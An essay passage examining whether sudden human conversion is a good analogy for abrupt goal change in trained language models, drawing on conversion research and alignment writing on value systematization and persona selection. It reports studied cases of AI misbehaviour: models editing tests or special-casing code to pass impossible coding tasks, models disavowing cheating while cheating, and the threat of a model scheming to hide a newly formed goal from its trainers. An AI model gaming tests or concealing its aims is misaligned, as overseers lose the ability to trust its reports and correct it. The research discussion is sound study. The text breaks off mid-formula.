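# Where the analogy between human conversion and sudden goal change in neural networks breaks down

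## What conversion is and what would count as its equivalent in training

Conversion is a radical change in a person's identity, worldview and life goals. It may be religious or political, and it may take weeks or many years. The cases that attract most attention are fast. Someone with no settled purpose encounters a movement, and a few months later their work, friendships and plans all serve its cause. Neural networks, the learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sometimes change sharply during a short stretch of training. People sometimes use this comparison to argue that a network could abruptly acquire a single overriding goal while its developers are training it to do something else. How well the comparison supports that argument depends on what conversion is and what event in training would count as its equivalent.

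### What changes in a convert

Psychologists and sociologists have argued about conversion for more than a century and still agree on little, though most researchers accept that the change is radical. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, review definitions that range from a rapid change of personality to a "reorientation of the soul". The psychologist William James gave the definition closest to the question about networks in 1902. He described a divided and unhappy self that becomes unified, with religious aims moving from the periphery to the centre of the person's energy. Zinnbauer and Pargament also cite a study of 17 converts at Harvard and Radcliffe in the 1970s, in which all but one gave up drugs and alcohol and nearly half changed their career plans towards the helping professions.

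Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999), in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, concluded that conversion changes a person's purposes, values and identity but leaves core traits mostly the same. Someone who was irritable before converting, for example, may well be irritable afterwards.

The sociologist Richard Travisano separated conversion from a milder change that he called alternation. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, report his distinction: conversion reorganizes identity, meaning and life, whereas alternation is a variation on a theme the person already knew. When they sorted ten case studies of religious groups, five fell on each side. Recruits to the early Unification Church had mostly converted, and recruits to the Mormons had mostly alternated. (The vocabulary is treacherous. Peter Berger had earlier used "alternation"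 for a near-total transformation of identity, as Karlenzig records in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. Here the word has Travisano's sense.)

Greil and Rudy were least sure of this classification, because most of the researchers had counted people who joined and few had tried to measure whether anyone's identity had changed. But active members of one UFO cult had lasting doubts about its teachings, and some Hare Krishna devotees committed to the movement well before they understood its ideas. Joining a group is different from converting, and outward conduct alone may not show which has happened. The same problem arises with language models.

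Conversion, as defined here, can be sudden or gradual. Rambo (1989) placed the two at opposite ends of a continuum, and Zinnbauer and Pargament, who compared 130 Christian college students, found that converts differed clearly from students whose religion had not changed but not much from those who had gradually become more religious. Only the sudden cases bear on whether a network could change abruptly. Conversion need not be religious either. Zinnbauer and Pargament would class a political convert as someone who has changed ideology, since nothing sacred is involved, but reorganizing a life around a party is as relevant to a question about goals as reorganizing it around a church.

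### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps so that the output improves by some measure. That measure differs from one stage of training to the next.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) show in *The Persona Selection Model* why this takes more than a knowledge of grammar. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants.

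Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through a series of fine-tuning stages. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference optimization, it receives pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts without example answers to imitate, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This last stage leaves the most room for unexpected behavior, because the developers specify the score but leave the model to find a way to achieve it.

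*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips. Post-training the first version built for step-by-step reasoning took about nine more days. That version learned from roughly 2.25 million example answers and then from 200,000 preference pairs, in which a strong model had typically written the better answer and a much weaker model the worse one. Reinforcement learning drew on a pool of about 100,000 prompts. It ran for 750 steps in that version and 2,300 in a later release, and performance was still rising when the team stopped for lack of computing power.

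During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment. Anyone with access can later test the model as it was before a change. *Olmo 3* came with its checkpoints, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used such releases from three base models to follow a change from one post-training stage to the next. Scholars of religion have no equivalent. Most of what they know about a convert's earlier state comes from the convert's later account, as Greil and Rudy complain.

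### Four things that "its values changed" can mean

Someone who says that a model's values changed during training could mean any of four things. The model's stated opinions may have changed, so that it answers differently when asked what it approves of. It may have a new disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, which need not serve any goal. It may enact a different persona, a character with traits, beliefs and aims that a language model can represent and play. Or it may have a new goal, an outcome it pursues across many situations, adjusting its means when obstacles appear.

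Cheating on programming tests shows how far apart these can be. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models small coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. One task asked for a function that recognizes palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A model could pass all five tests only by editing the test file or adding a special exception to its code. Two Claude models never did this, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did it in 86% of its episodes.

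GPT-5.6's stated opinions did not predict its behavior. Ozer and Nti had earlier given seven models written workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models took the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas, and GPT-5.6 never took it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had already described models that disavow cheating when asked and cheat anyway. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between stated values and behavior in dialogue, even when models reasoned explicitly before acting. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values ten models declared and the values their decisions expressed, and a similar mismatch in people. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) surveys models' opinions by having a second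 model rate their answers about cheating from 0 (strong disapproval) to 100 (strong approval). Such a survey measures the views a model states, which are only a limited guide to how it will act.

Ozer and Nti changed the persona in the dilemmas by instructing the same models to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation. Shortcuts rose from 1 in 700 to 64 in 700. The models were playing a different character, with no training in between.

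One further experiment suggests that passing the tests was not a goal for the models that cheated, or not an overriding one. Ozer and Nti added a sentence to the task saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it, and none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes. A model whose overriding goal was to pass would have looked for a way around that sentence. A different goal could still explain the behavior, since a model that aims to please whoever set the task might also cheat when the instruction is unclear and stop when it is clear, but the cheating by itself establishes only a disposition and not a goal.

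A model's character and one of its dispositions can also diverge during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded gaming. The model learned to cheat on impossible coding tasks. On short written tasks unlike those environments, however, it still cheated less than a model given the same reinforcement learning without the constitution. The cheating had generalized only partly, and some of the trained character still influenced the model's behavior on the written tasks.

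Persona and goal are harder to separate, because a persona has its own aims. A persona shift is a change in which character a model enacts by default, or in that character's traits. Such a shift may introduce new aims for the character without giving the underlying network new aims. Anthropic, which makes Claude, considers it an open question whether post-training also gives models goals beyond those of the character they play. The question matters most for emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

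### The hypothesis

The event that would resemble a sudden conversion is a goal reorganization, in which one goal replaces many separate dispositions or a new governing goal replaces an old one. The resemblance is meaningful only if four things are true of the reorganization.

The change is abrupt, meaning that it takes up a small share of training. Researchers call a large change in a network's behavior or internal structure a phase transition when it happens this abruptly. Calendar time would be the wrong measure. The post-training of the first large Olmo 3 reasoning model took about nine days, so even a change spread evenly across it would look sudden beside a human conversion that took months.

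A new goal makes previously unrelated behaviors serve the same outcome, so they change together when the way to reach that outcome changes. A model that cheats on tests and also flatters its users counts as having two separate dispositions until someone shows that both serve one end.

A conversion lasts and sustains itself. For a model, lasting means surviving further training, and the evidence on whether deliberately trained traits do so is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite training against scheming whose effects weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning, but also trained values that a small amount of contrary data erased. Being self-sustaining is a stricter condition. Converts seek out fellow believers and avoid people who might talk them out of their new commitment, so the commitment helps create the conditions that preserve it. A trait that persists in a model only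 because nobody has trained it away does not meet this condition.

To count as the equivalent of conversion, a change in a model must be one its trainers did not intend. This excludes the change a company makes by writing a constitution and training a model on it, however fast and thorough that change is. The condition fits the human cases awkwardly, because religious movements usually intend to convert their recruits, and Greil and Rudy argue that the successful ones organize themselves to do so.

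The hypothesis matters because of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its trainers so it can pursue them later. A goal that formed abruptly between two safety tests could give a model a reason to scheme before anyone knew to look for the goal.

### Candidate counterparts

Here, a counterpart is a feature of model training or use that plays the same causal role as a feature of conversion, not one that merely resembles it. The features of conversion come from research on converts, including the Lofland-Stark model, a list of seven conditions for conversion drawn from one early study of the Unification Church. Crisis has the longest history in this research. In a 1989 study cited by Zinnbauer and Pargament, 80% of converts reported serious distress in the two years before their conversion. Self-narrative covers what sociologists call biographical reconstruction, in which converts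 retell their past in terms of their new worldview. McKinnon points out that researchers have often mistaken this retold past for a cause of the conversion. On duration, Chirico, Pizzolante and colleagues found in *Defining Transformative Experiences* (2022) that most researchers expect transformative changes to be long-lasting and even irreversible, whether they happen suddenly or build up in small steps.

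| Feature | In human conversion | Candidate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Distress or lasting tension beforehand | Conflicting rewards, or tasks with no honest solution |
| Group | Close ties and intensive contact with members | Human raters, users, or other models |
| Practice | Repeated prayer, study, meetings or campaigning | Repeated rewarded attempts in reinforcement learning |
| Self-narrative | A retold past that leads up to the conversion | The model's descriptions of itself, or training documents about it |
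| Identity | Seeing oneself as a different kind of person | The persona the model enacts by default |
| Cost | Lost friends, career or respectability | Reward forgone, or abilities lost |
| Duration | Years, often a lifetime | Survival through later stages of training |

How much any of these pairings can prove depends on whether facts about people are evidence about networks, which is disputed. One view is that they are, because people and networks are both large learning systems, and what happens in one shows what such systems can do. A second view is that they are not, because people and networks learn so differently. Even Marks and colleagues, who favor describing AI assistants in human terms, grant this difference. Their persona selection model is an example of a third view, that models pick up human patterns from the text they learn to predict. On this view, a network might come to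 act like a convert because converts appear in so much of what people have written.

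## Whether people are evidence about trained networks

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. In 2022 they argued that alignment theorists were neglecting their best evidence. People are the only general-purpose learners that anyone has watched form values. Theorists had often started instead from idealized agents defined by equations and asked how to make such an agent want, for example, to produce diamonds. Nobody could be sure such questions had answers, but questions about how people form values do. Genes contain no description of a particular child, yet most parents come to love theirs, so some process must lead from crude innate rewards to attachment to a specific person. Turner and Pope wanted researchers to find out how that process works and whether it would also work in a machine.

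Shard theory, of which Pope is a leading proponent, is based on the same idea. Filan (2023), who interviewed him about it, describes it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The theory treats a mind as a collection of desires, each active in particular contexts.

Some readers doubted that human mechanisms would carry over to machines. People may treat each other decently partly because they have roughly equal power, which a very powerful machine would not share with them. Defenders of the essay answered that nobody can tell which mechanisms would carry over without first understanding them. They pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keeps birds in the air also works for cargo planes. They also objected when pessimists argued that powerful AIs will neglect the weak because many people do, saying this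 was only an analogy because it leaves out how caring or neglect comes about. The argument that networks may convert suddenly because people do has the same weakness. Turner and Pope's case is a good reason to study how converts' goals change, but it gives no reason to expect the same outcome in a network until someone knows what produces it in people.

### How several values could become one

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process that would look much more like conversion. An agent begins with several separately learned values, then forms a concept that is simpler than the whole list and broad enough to cover most of it. It comes to care about that concept for its own sake and to treat the old values as special cases of it or as means to it. Where an old value conflicts with the broad one, the agent favors the broad one. Ngo models this process on the history of physics,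 in which Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians start with moral intuitions much like other people's and end up caring mainly about welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Someone who once valued honesty for itself might conclude that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that increases welfare. In his milder examples, people extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle, or combine separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist. A childhood wish to win games can also grow into a desire for large-scale achievement.

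How far anyone goes in replacing a list of values with one broad value depends on how they weigh simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values they already have. Utilitarianism attracts people who care far more about simplicity.

He expects training to give a network a mixture of values at first. Users would approve of some, such as obedience and honesty, and reward others by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy or stockpiling resources. Networks have a known bias towards simple solutions, which developers often strengthen on purpose. A model that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling could therefore come to treat all three as cases of gaining power over the world. It might then keep its better values only as tactics, which would be a full goal reorganization.

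The theory doesn't require goals to change quickly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, works in small steps, so values should shift slowly by default. But Ngo thinks the distance a network's parameters have moved is a poor measure of how much its values have changed, because most values could survive while former ends became mere means. An unfamiliar situation might also trigger the change, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. These points don't establish how quickly goals would change, and none of Ngo's human examples is a sudden conversion.

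He also gives reasons to expect less of it in machines. People systematize their morals but seldom their taste in food, so moral examples may exaggerate how strong the tendency is. Human brains are also more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so they need simple values more. The process can also go in reverse. Someone who wanted a successful career in general may come to want a few particular achievements, and a model that valued acquiring resources might keep only a desire for money if money were the only resource in its later training.

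Several objections in the comments on the post concern the human examples. One commenter doubted that avowed utilitarians had systematized their values, and said that many of them seemed instead to have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicted with their other parts and sometimes suppressed them. Another compared a written moral theory to a map, and argued that the person's real values stay the same and that acting against them still feels bad. Ngo had already pointed out in the same exchange that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and that a theory has to account for this. The difference does need explaining, but people with more systematic opinions may only have a more systematic verbal part. Only conduct could settle this, for instance whether utilitarians do what their theory requires when everyone they know would disapprove.

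A further objection is that an agent that cares about three things has no apparent reason to start caring about a fourth that summarizes them. It could use the summary as a shortcut in planning and keep checking it against the originals. Ngo replied that the originals are usually too vague to serve as a check. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push a man onto the tracks to the same effect, even though they also think that using a lever makes no moral difference. Ngo argued that a capable mind would notice that its rules are inconsistent and repair them. Another participant observed that people often follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time, and asked why the inconsistency should call for a repair. Ngo's reply does make systematization likely in agents that value consistency,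 but it does not establish whether training produces such agents.

Whether people are evidence about networks may depend most on why people systematize their values. They seem to do it mainly when they reason explicitly about ethics, as one critic noted, and gradient descent does not reason. Ngo allows for this, since a model might reason its way to a broader value, and further training might then fix that value in its parameters. Another commenter suggested that people simplify their values partly because a short list of popular values is easier to display to a community. If that is right, the human examples depend on an audience, and a bias towards simple solutions would not be enough to reproduce them.

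### What the existence of converts proves

The human record can also support a more modest argument, which needs no theory of how conversion works:

1. People acquire many of their aims by learning during their lifetimes.
2. Some people bring most of their activities under one new goal within weeks or months.
3. Therefore a system that acquires aims by learning can undergo an abrupt goal reorganization.

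If the premises are true, this argument refutes the claim that gradual learning rules out abrupt reorganization. It does not show that trained networks can reorganize abruptly. Networks also acquire their tendencies by learning, but the fact that some learners can reorganize this way does not mean that all can.

The argument also provides no estimate of how often conversion happens. It shows only that conversion is possible, and one well-documented case establishes that as firmly as a thousand do. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to count the people who faced similar circumstances and did not convert. Even if they had an exact human rate, such as conversions per thousand adults per year, there would be no obvious way to translate it into training steps.

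The second premise relies heavily on what converts later say about their earlier lives, and the first is true only of learners with a good deal built in. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains a theory by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that the brain has two interacting subsystems. A learning subsystem adjusts itself through experience, much as an artificial network does. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape what it learns. The existence of converts therefore shows only what is possible for the two subsystems together.

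### Evolution is a separate analogy

Many objections to reasoning from people to machines are about a different analogy, which compares natural selection to training. Natural selection favored traits that left more surviving relatives (inclusive genetic fitness), yet hardly anyone consciously pursues inclusive genetic fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, takes this as evidence that training an AI on an objective will not make it pursue that objective.

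Pope (2022), who wants researchers to learn from people, rejects this comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. Pope points out that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped genes, the genes built a learning process and reward circuits, and these shaped values over a lifetime of experience. Training adjusts a network directly, as experience adjusts a brain. Researchers can also study billions of human lives, and can even intervene in them, whereas the species evolved only once, long ago. And no early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favored those who cared about it.

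Pope, a leading advocate of the lifetime comparison, roughly estimated how much weight each source of evidence about learned values should get. He gave about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including experiments on networks. He later added that he had shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning, so he came to rely less on that comparison as direct evidence improved.

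*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is about a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Human abilities did leap ahead of what evolution had built, and Pope attributes this to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Once people could pass some of it on, progress accelerated enormously. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so they can't expect a comparable gain.

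He concludes more generally that a past event is no evidence about AI if researchers understand what caused it and that cause is absent from AI development. For example, if one company's cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, that is no evidence that other companies' cars will explode. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule, applied consistently, would rule out nearly every argument from past cases. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history, including the claim that what other animals learn is lost when they die.

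Conversion happens within one lifetime, so Pope's points about genes and culture do not apply to it. His rule does apply, but it would exclude conversion as evidence only if researchers understood its cause well enough to say that training lacks it, and they do not understand it nearly that well. Converts are therefore weak evidence about networks, whereas Pope considers evolution no evidence at all.

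Even the comparison between training and a human lifetime is disputed. Some people instead compare training to evolution, and a human lifetime to what happens inside a model while it reads a single long prompt. On that view, one would look for a conversion during a long conversation. It would leave the model's parameters unchanged and would not carry over to a new conversation.

### How to choose a comparison

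Matthew Barnett, who writes about the risks of AI, objects to most of the analogies in that debate because people choose them for the picture they evoke. One well-known analogy compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should not be a golden retriever. He accepts using analogies to explain or illustrate an idea, but thinks anyone using one as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including the dull ones, and find out how often the outcome occurs.

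By that standard, sudden converts are a poor sample because they leave out everyone whose aims might have been reorganized but were not. This includes the students in Zinnbauer and Pargament's comparison whose religion stayed the same, people who attended a few meetings and lost interest, and the great many who reach old age with much the same commitments they had when young.

Barnett would prefer detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. Critics replied that the systems in question do not exist yet, and that extrapolating from current ones is also reasoning by comparison. One critic suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival analogy and saying where AI falls between the two. For conversion, a good rival is learning a skill. A commenter under Ngo's post described how chess players start with simple rules and then learn many exceptions, which make the rules more and more detailed.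 A network that learned this way would acquire more dispositions, and more specific ones, without gaining a new goal. Another commenter answered that chess does have one overriding aim, winning. But the player had that aim from the first lesson, and gets better at winning without reorganizing anything else.

### Social drives that models may lack

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, gives a more specific reason to expect a difference. He proposes that human brains have an innate reward for being liked, which he calls Approval Reward. You feel good when a friend is paying attention to you and seems pleased, and bad when she seems displeased. The same happens, less strongly, when she is absent and you imagine her reaction. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day, and that the desires people are proud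 of are largely the ones their friends and idols would admire.

His account would explain why people accept changes in their own goals so easily. A machine without Approval Reward that wants to cure cancer would also want to keep that goal, because losing it would make a cure less likely. People have less reason to keep their goals, because they may well want a new one if it would impress those they admire.

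Byrnes's account fits converts, though it is not about them. A recruit who gains new friends and heroes also gains a new audience, real or imagined, and comes to value what that audience admires. Approval is also immediate. Byrnes argues that someone saving for a car feels proud long before buying it. Similar pride may help a convert get through months of unpaid campaigning.

Systems trained purely by reinforcement learning have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it in, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that. Language models behave somewhat as if they had it, which he attributes to their imitation of people. He takes no position on whether more powerful models would still behave this way. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) warns that even a faithful copy of the drive might produce different behavior, because people grow up with a human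 body, in a human culture and at human speed. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems.

Approval Reward is still a hypothesis. Byrnes calls his account of the brain circuit behind it a sketch, and nobody has shown that conversion depends on Approval Reward. He isn't reassured by its absence in machines, because he expects machines without it to pursue their goals ruthlessly. Ngo expects a capable mind to simplify its values when it reflects on them, whereas Byrnes expects reflection mainly to make a machine without Approval Reward better at pursuing its existing goals.

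### Which similarities count

*Analogy bank for AI safety* describes arguments of this kind as inferring that one thing has a feature because another thing has it and the two are sufficiently similar in the relevant ways. It is hard to say which ways are relevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse worked on this problem in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the scheme that grew from her work and from earlier work by the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between two things, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the better-known thing that may or may not have an equivalent in the other.

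| | People | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Experience and reward shape behavior through many small changes | Examples and reward shape behavior through many small changes |
| Negative analogy | A body, innate social drives and one continuous life | No body or innate drives; developers can copy a model or restore an earlier version |
| Neutral analogy | One goal can abruptly replace many separate concerns | Unknown |

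Simply counting the similarities would be a mistake, although John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. All of this is true of Jupiter, which is uninhabitable. The pharmacologist Schaumann had fewer similarities to go on in 1934, when he was testing meperidine. The compound resembled morphine chemically and made the tails of mice curl into an S, which had previously been seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects, and it proved to be an effective painkiller. His similarities were stronger evidence than Reid's because a drug's structure helps to cause its effects.

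Hesse therefore looked at the connections within each side of an analogy as well as the resemblances between the two sides. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the connections within each side of her comparison of sound with light as causal. She used "causal" loosely. The examples Nappo quotes include the relation of an atmosphere to human life and of wave motion to reflection.

A feature of human converts supports a prediction about neural networks only if it helped cause the conversions and has a counterpart in the networks. If the feature did nothing to cause conversion, people who have it convert no more often, other things being equal, than people who lack it, so finding it in a network is no reason to expect a similar change there. If it did help cause conversion but nothing in a network plays the same part, the network lacks one of the reasons the change happened in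 people.

Passing the test does not by itself make the prediction likely, because a cause may work only in combination with others that networks lack. A failed test also leaves the outcome possible. Pope, for example, rejects the evolutionary argument for a sudden leap in AI abilities but still thinks that AI systems doing AI research could bring rapid progress. A network might likewise reorganize its goals for reasons peculiar to networks, and the human record would not help predict when. The test requires only evidence that a feature makes conversion more likely, not a full account of the mechanism. Where even that evidence is doubtful, any numerical estimate should be discounted.

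By this test, the most general similarity, that people and networks are both large learning systems, is weak evidence. People who never convert are large learning systems too, so the ability to learn may be a precondition of conversion, but it cannot explain why one person converts in a given month and a neighbor does not. A pressure towards simple values would be stronger evidence if it does cause people to unify their aims, although Ngo himself expects it to be weaker in machines. The desire for approval is a more plausible cause of conversion than either of these. Whether language models have a counterpart to it depends on what they pick up from the human writing they learn to predict.

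## The view that models take up characters learned from human text

Much of the human writing that language models learn from is about people who want approval, change their minds or join movements. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues attribute the humanlike behavior of AI assistants to this writing. They argue that during pretraining, a network learns to simulate the characters in its training text, including real people, fictional people and science fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. In their view, people who talk to Claude or ChatGPT are mostly talking to the Assistant, and can predict what the system will do by asking what that character would do.

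Marks and colleagues do not claim that the general idea is original. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus both argued in 2022 that a network that predicts text comes to model the people who produce it, and the blogger nostalgebraist returned to the idea in 2025. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a weighing of evidence about the Assistant's character. Beforehand, the network has in effect many competing hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Hypotheses that predicted the answers in the training examples gain weight, and the others lose it. Several survive, so the context of a conversation still affects which version of the Assistant appears.

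*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that a persona must keep the same values in every situation, just as a person can be formal at work and casual with friends without changing their values. On this account, post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including some its developers never intended.

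### Evidence from behavior and from inside the network

Some of the behavioral evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, told Anthropic employees that it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would train an assistant to write this, but it makes sense if the network is predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would say.

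Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI catastrophe. The model seems to have supplied the sort of secret goal that an AI in a story would have.

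Fine-tuning can also change much more than it directly teaches. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example giving the number of U.S. states as 38. According to Marks and colleagues, the training made a 19th-century speaker more likely, which led to the other answers. They explain emergent misalignment in the same way.

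One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so it would also have seemed natural for a model trained on such code to stay friendly. Marks replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that nobody could have presented the bird names as evidence of a modern speaker. The critic granted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection still has some force, because most of the evidence was already known when Marks and colleagues wrote the theory down.

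Measurements inside networks are less open to this objection. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's internal activity for every role and looked for the main ways the averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference separated fantastical characters from roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default Assistant was almost at the end with the evaluator and consultant. In two of the models, the zealot was among the five roles least like the Assistant.

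Lu and colleagues then ran the same answers through the base model of one of the three. The main differences between roles were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model, so post-training appears to have placed the Assistant in a range of characters that the network already distinguished. The base model processed the answers but did not write them, so the result does not show that it would have played the roles the same way. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar finding for emotion, which researchers could detect as accurately in the activity of base models as in that of post-trained models.

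The Assistant seems to have a special status among these characters. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had a Llama model summarize news articles in the voices of 22 characters, then asked it, in character, which summaries it had written. As the Assistant, it claimed most of the librarian's summaries and very few of the pirate's. As a pirate or a dragon, it tended to claim texts that were more predictable for that character than for the Assistant. No other character worked as well as the Assistant for this comparison. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the Assistant can remain a point of reference while the model plays a very different character.

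### An enacted convert

If Marks and colleagues are right, models resemble people because they imitate people, and the resemblance is not evidence that networks form goals the way people do. A novelist can write a convincing conversion without undergoing one. Training text contains many accounts of conversion, from Paul on the road to Damascus to the memoirs of people who joined a revolutionary party and later left it. To continue such a memoir, a network has to represent what the convert now wants and how converts talk. It can do this without the months of distress, new friends or sacrifices that can accompany a human conversion.

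On this view, a network that imitates text learns from converts' own retellings of their past, including the distortions. Sudden conversions also make better stories than gradual ones, so the written record probably overrepresents them. A model could therefore enact sudden conversions more readily than people undergo them, and the true rate among people would be a poor guide to the rate in models.

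An enacted commitment may also depend heavily on the setting, whereas a human convert would be expected to keep the new faith across settings. In 2025 Anthropic described a tendency of its Claude models to drift into spiritual language when two copies talked to each other, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Later models seemed to have lost this tendency. In *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, Korpman (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behavior in such conversations, but 98% when a single copy produced a monologue.

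Marks and colleagues raise the stranger possibility that the network simulates a whole story with the Assistant as one of its characters. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a mild chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. An Assistant in a similar story would be sincerely helpful at first and corrupt later, without ever planning to change. Examining the character's present aims would not reveal the coming change, because the change would come from the plot.

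Characters also come with aims. If training moved a model from the Assistant to a zealot, its advice, its flattery and its willingness to deceive might all change together, because all three would serve the zealot's cause. This would look like a reorganization of goals, but the network would have already learned the zealot and his cause during pretraining. Nothing like the process Ngo describes, in which an agent merges its separate values into a broader one, would have taken place.

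### How steady evidence can look like a jump

A simple calculation shows how a change of character could be abrupt. Suppose that the network's hypotheses about the Assistant come down to two, a benign character and a malicious one, and that the odds before fine-tuning are 99 to 1 in favor of the benign one. Suppose also that each fine-tuning example is 1.2 times as probable if the character is malicious as it is if the character is benign. This number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio once for each example. After *n* examples, the odds in favor of the malicious character are

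1.2ⁿ ÷ 99.

| Examples seen | Probability of the malicious character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 13 | 10% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 37 | 90% |
| 50 | 99% |

Each fine-tuning example multiplies the odds of a malicious character by the same modest factor, so the odds form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They are about even after 25 examples, and the probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 24 examples, or 0.4% of a run of 6,000. Someone who tested a checkpoint every 500 examples would find a benign character at the start and a malicious one at the next test, and could easily conclude that something dramatic had happened in between.

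Making the malicious character much rarer at the start would help little. If it began at 1 in 10,000, the odds would become even after about 51 examples instead of 25, and its probability would still take 24 examples to rise from 10% to 90%. Mixed evidence would help more, because if half the examples favored the benign character by the same factor, the odds would not change overall.

Multiplying by 1.2 for each example assumes that the examples are independent, meaning that once the character is known, one example gives no further information about the next. Real fine-tuning sets often break this assumption. Their examples may come from one template or share one kind of flaw, so the hundredth adds little to the first ninety-nine. If every example is a copy of the first, the whole set counts as one example, and the probability of the malicious character only rises to 1.2%.

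Prompts provide a test of what happens between these extremes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave a small Llama model up to 128 sample answers from a character such as a psychopath or a narcissist, who was responding to statements with yes or no. They then measured how probable the model made that character's answer to a new statement. The probability changed slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off, much as in the table. But the evidence added up more slowly than independent examples would allow. Their formula is

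log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

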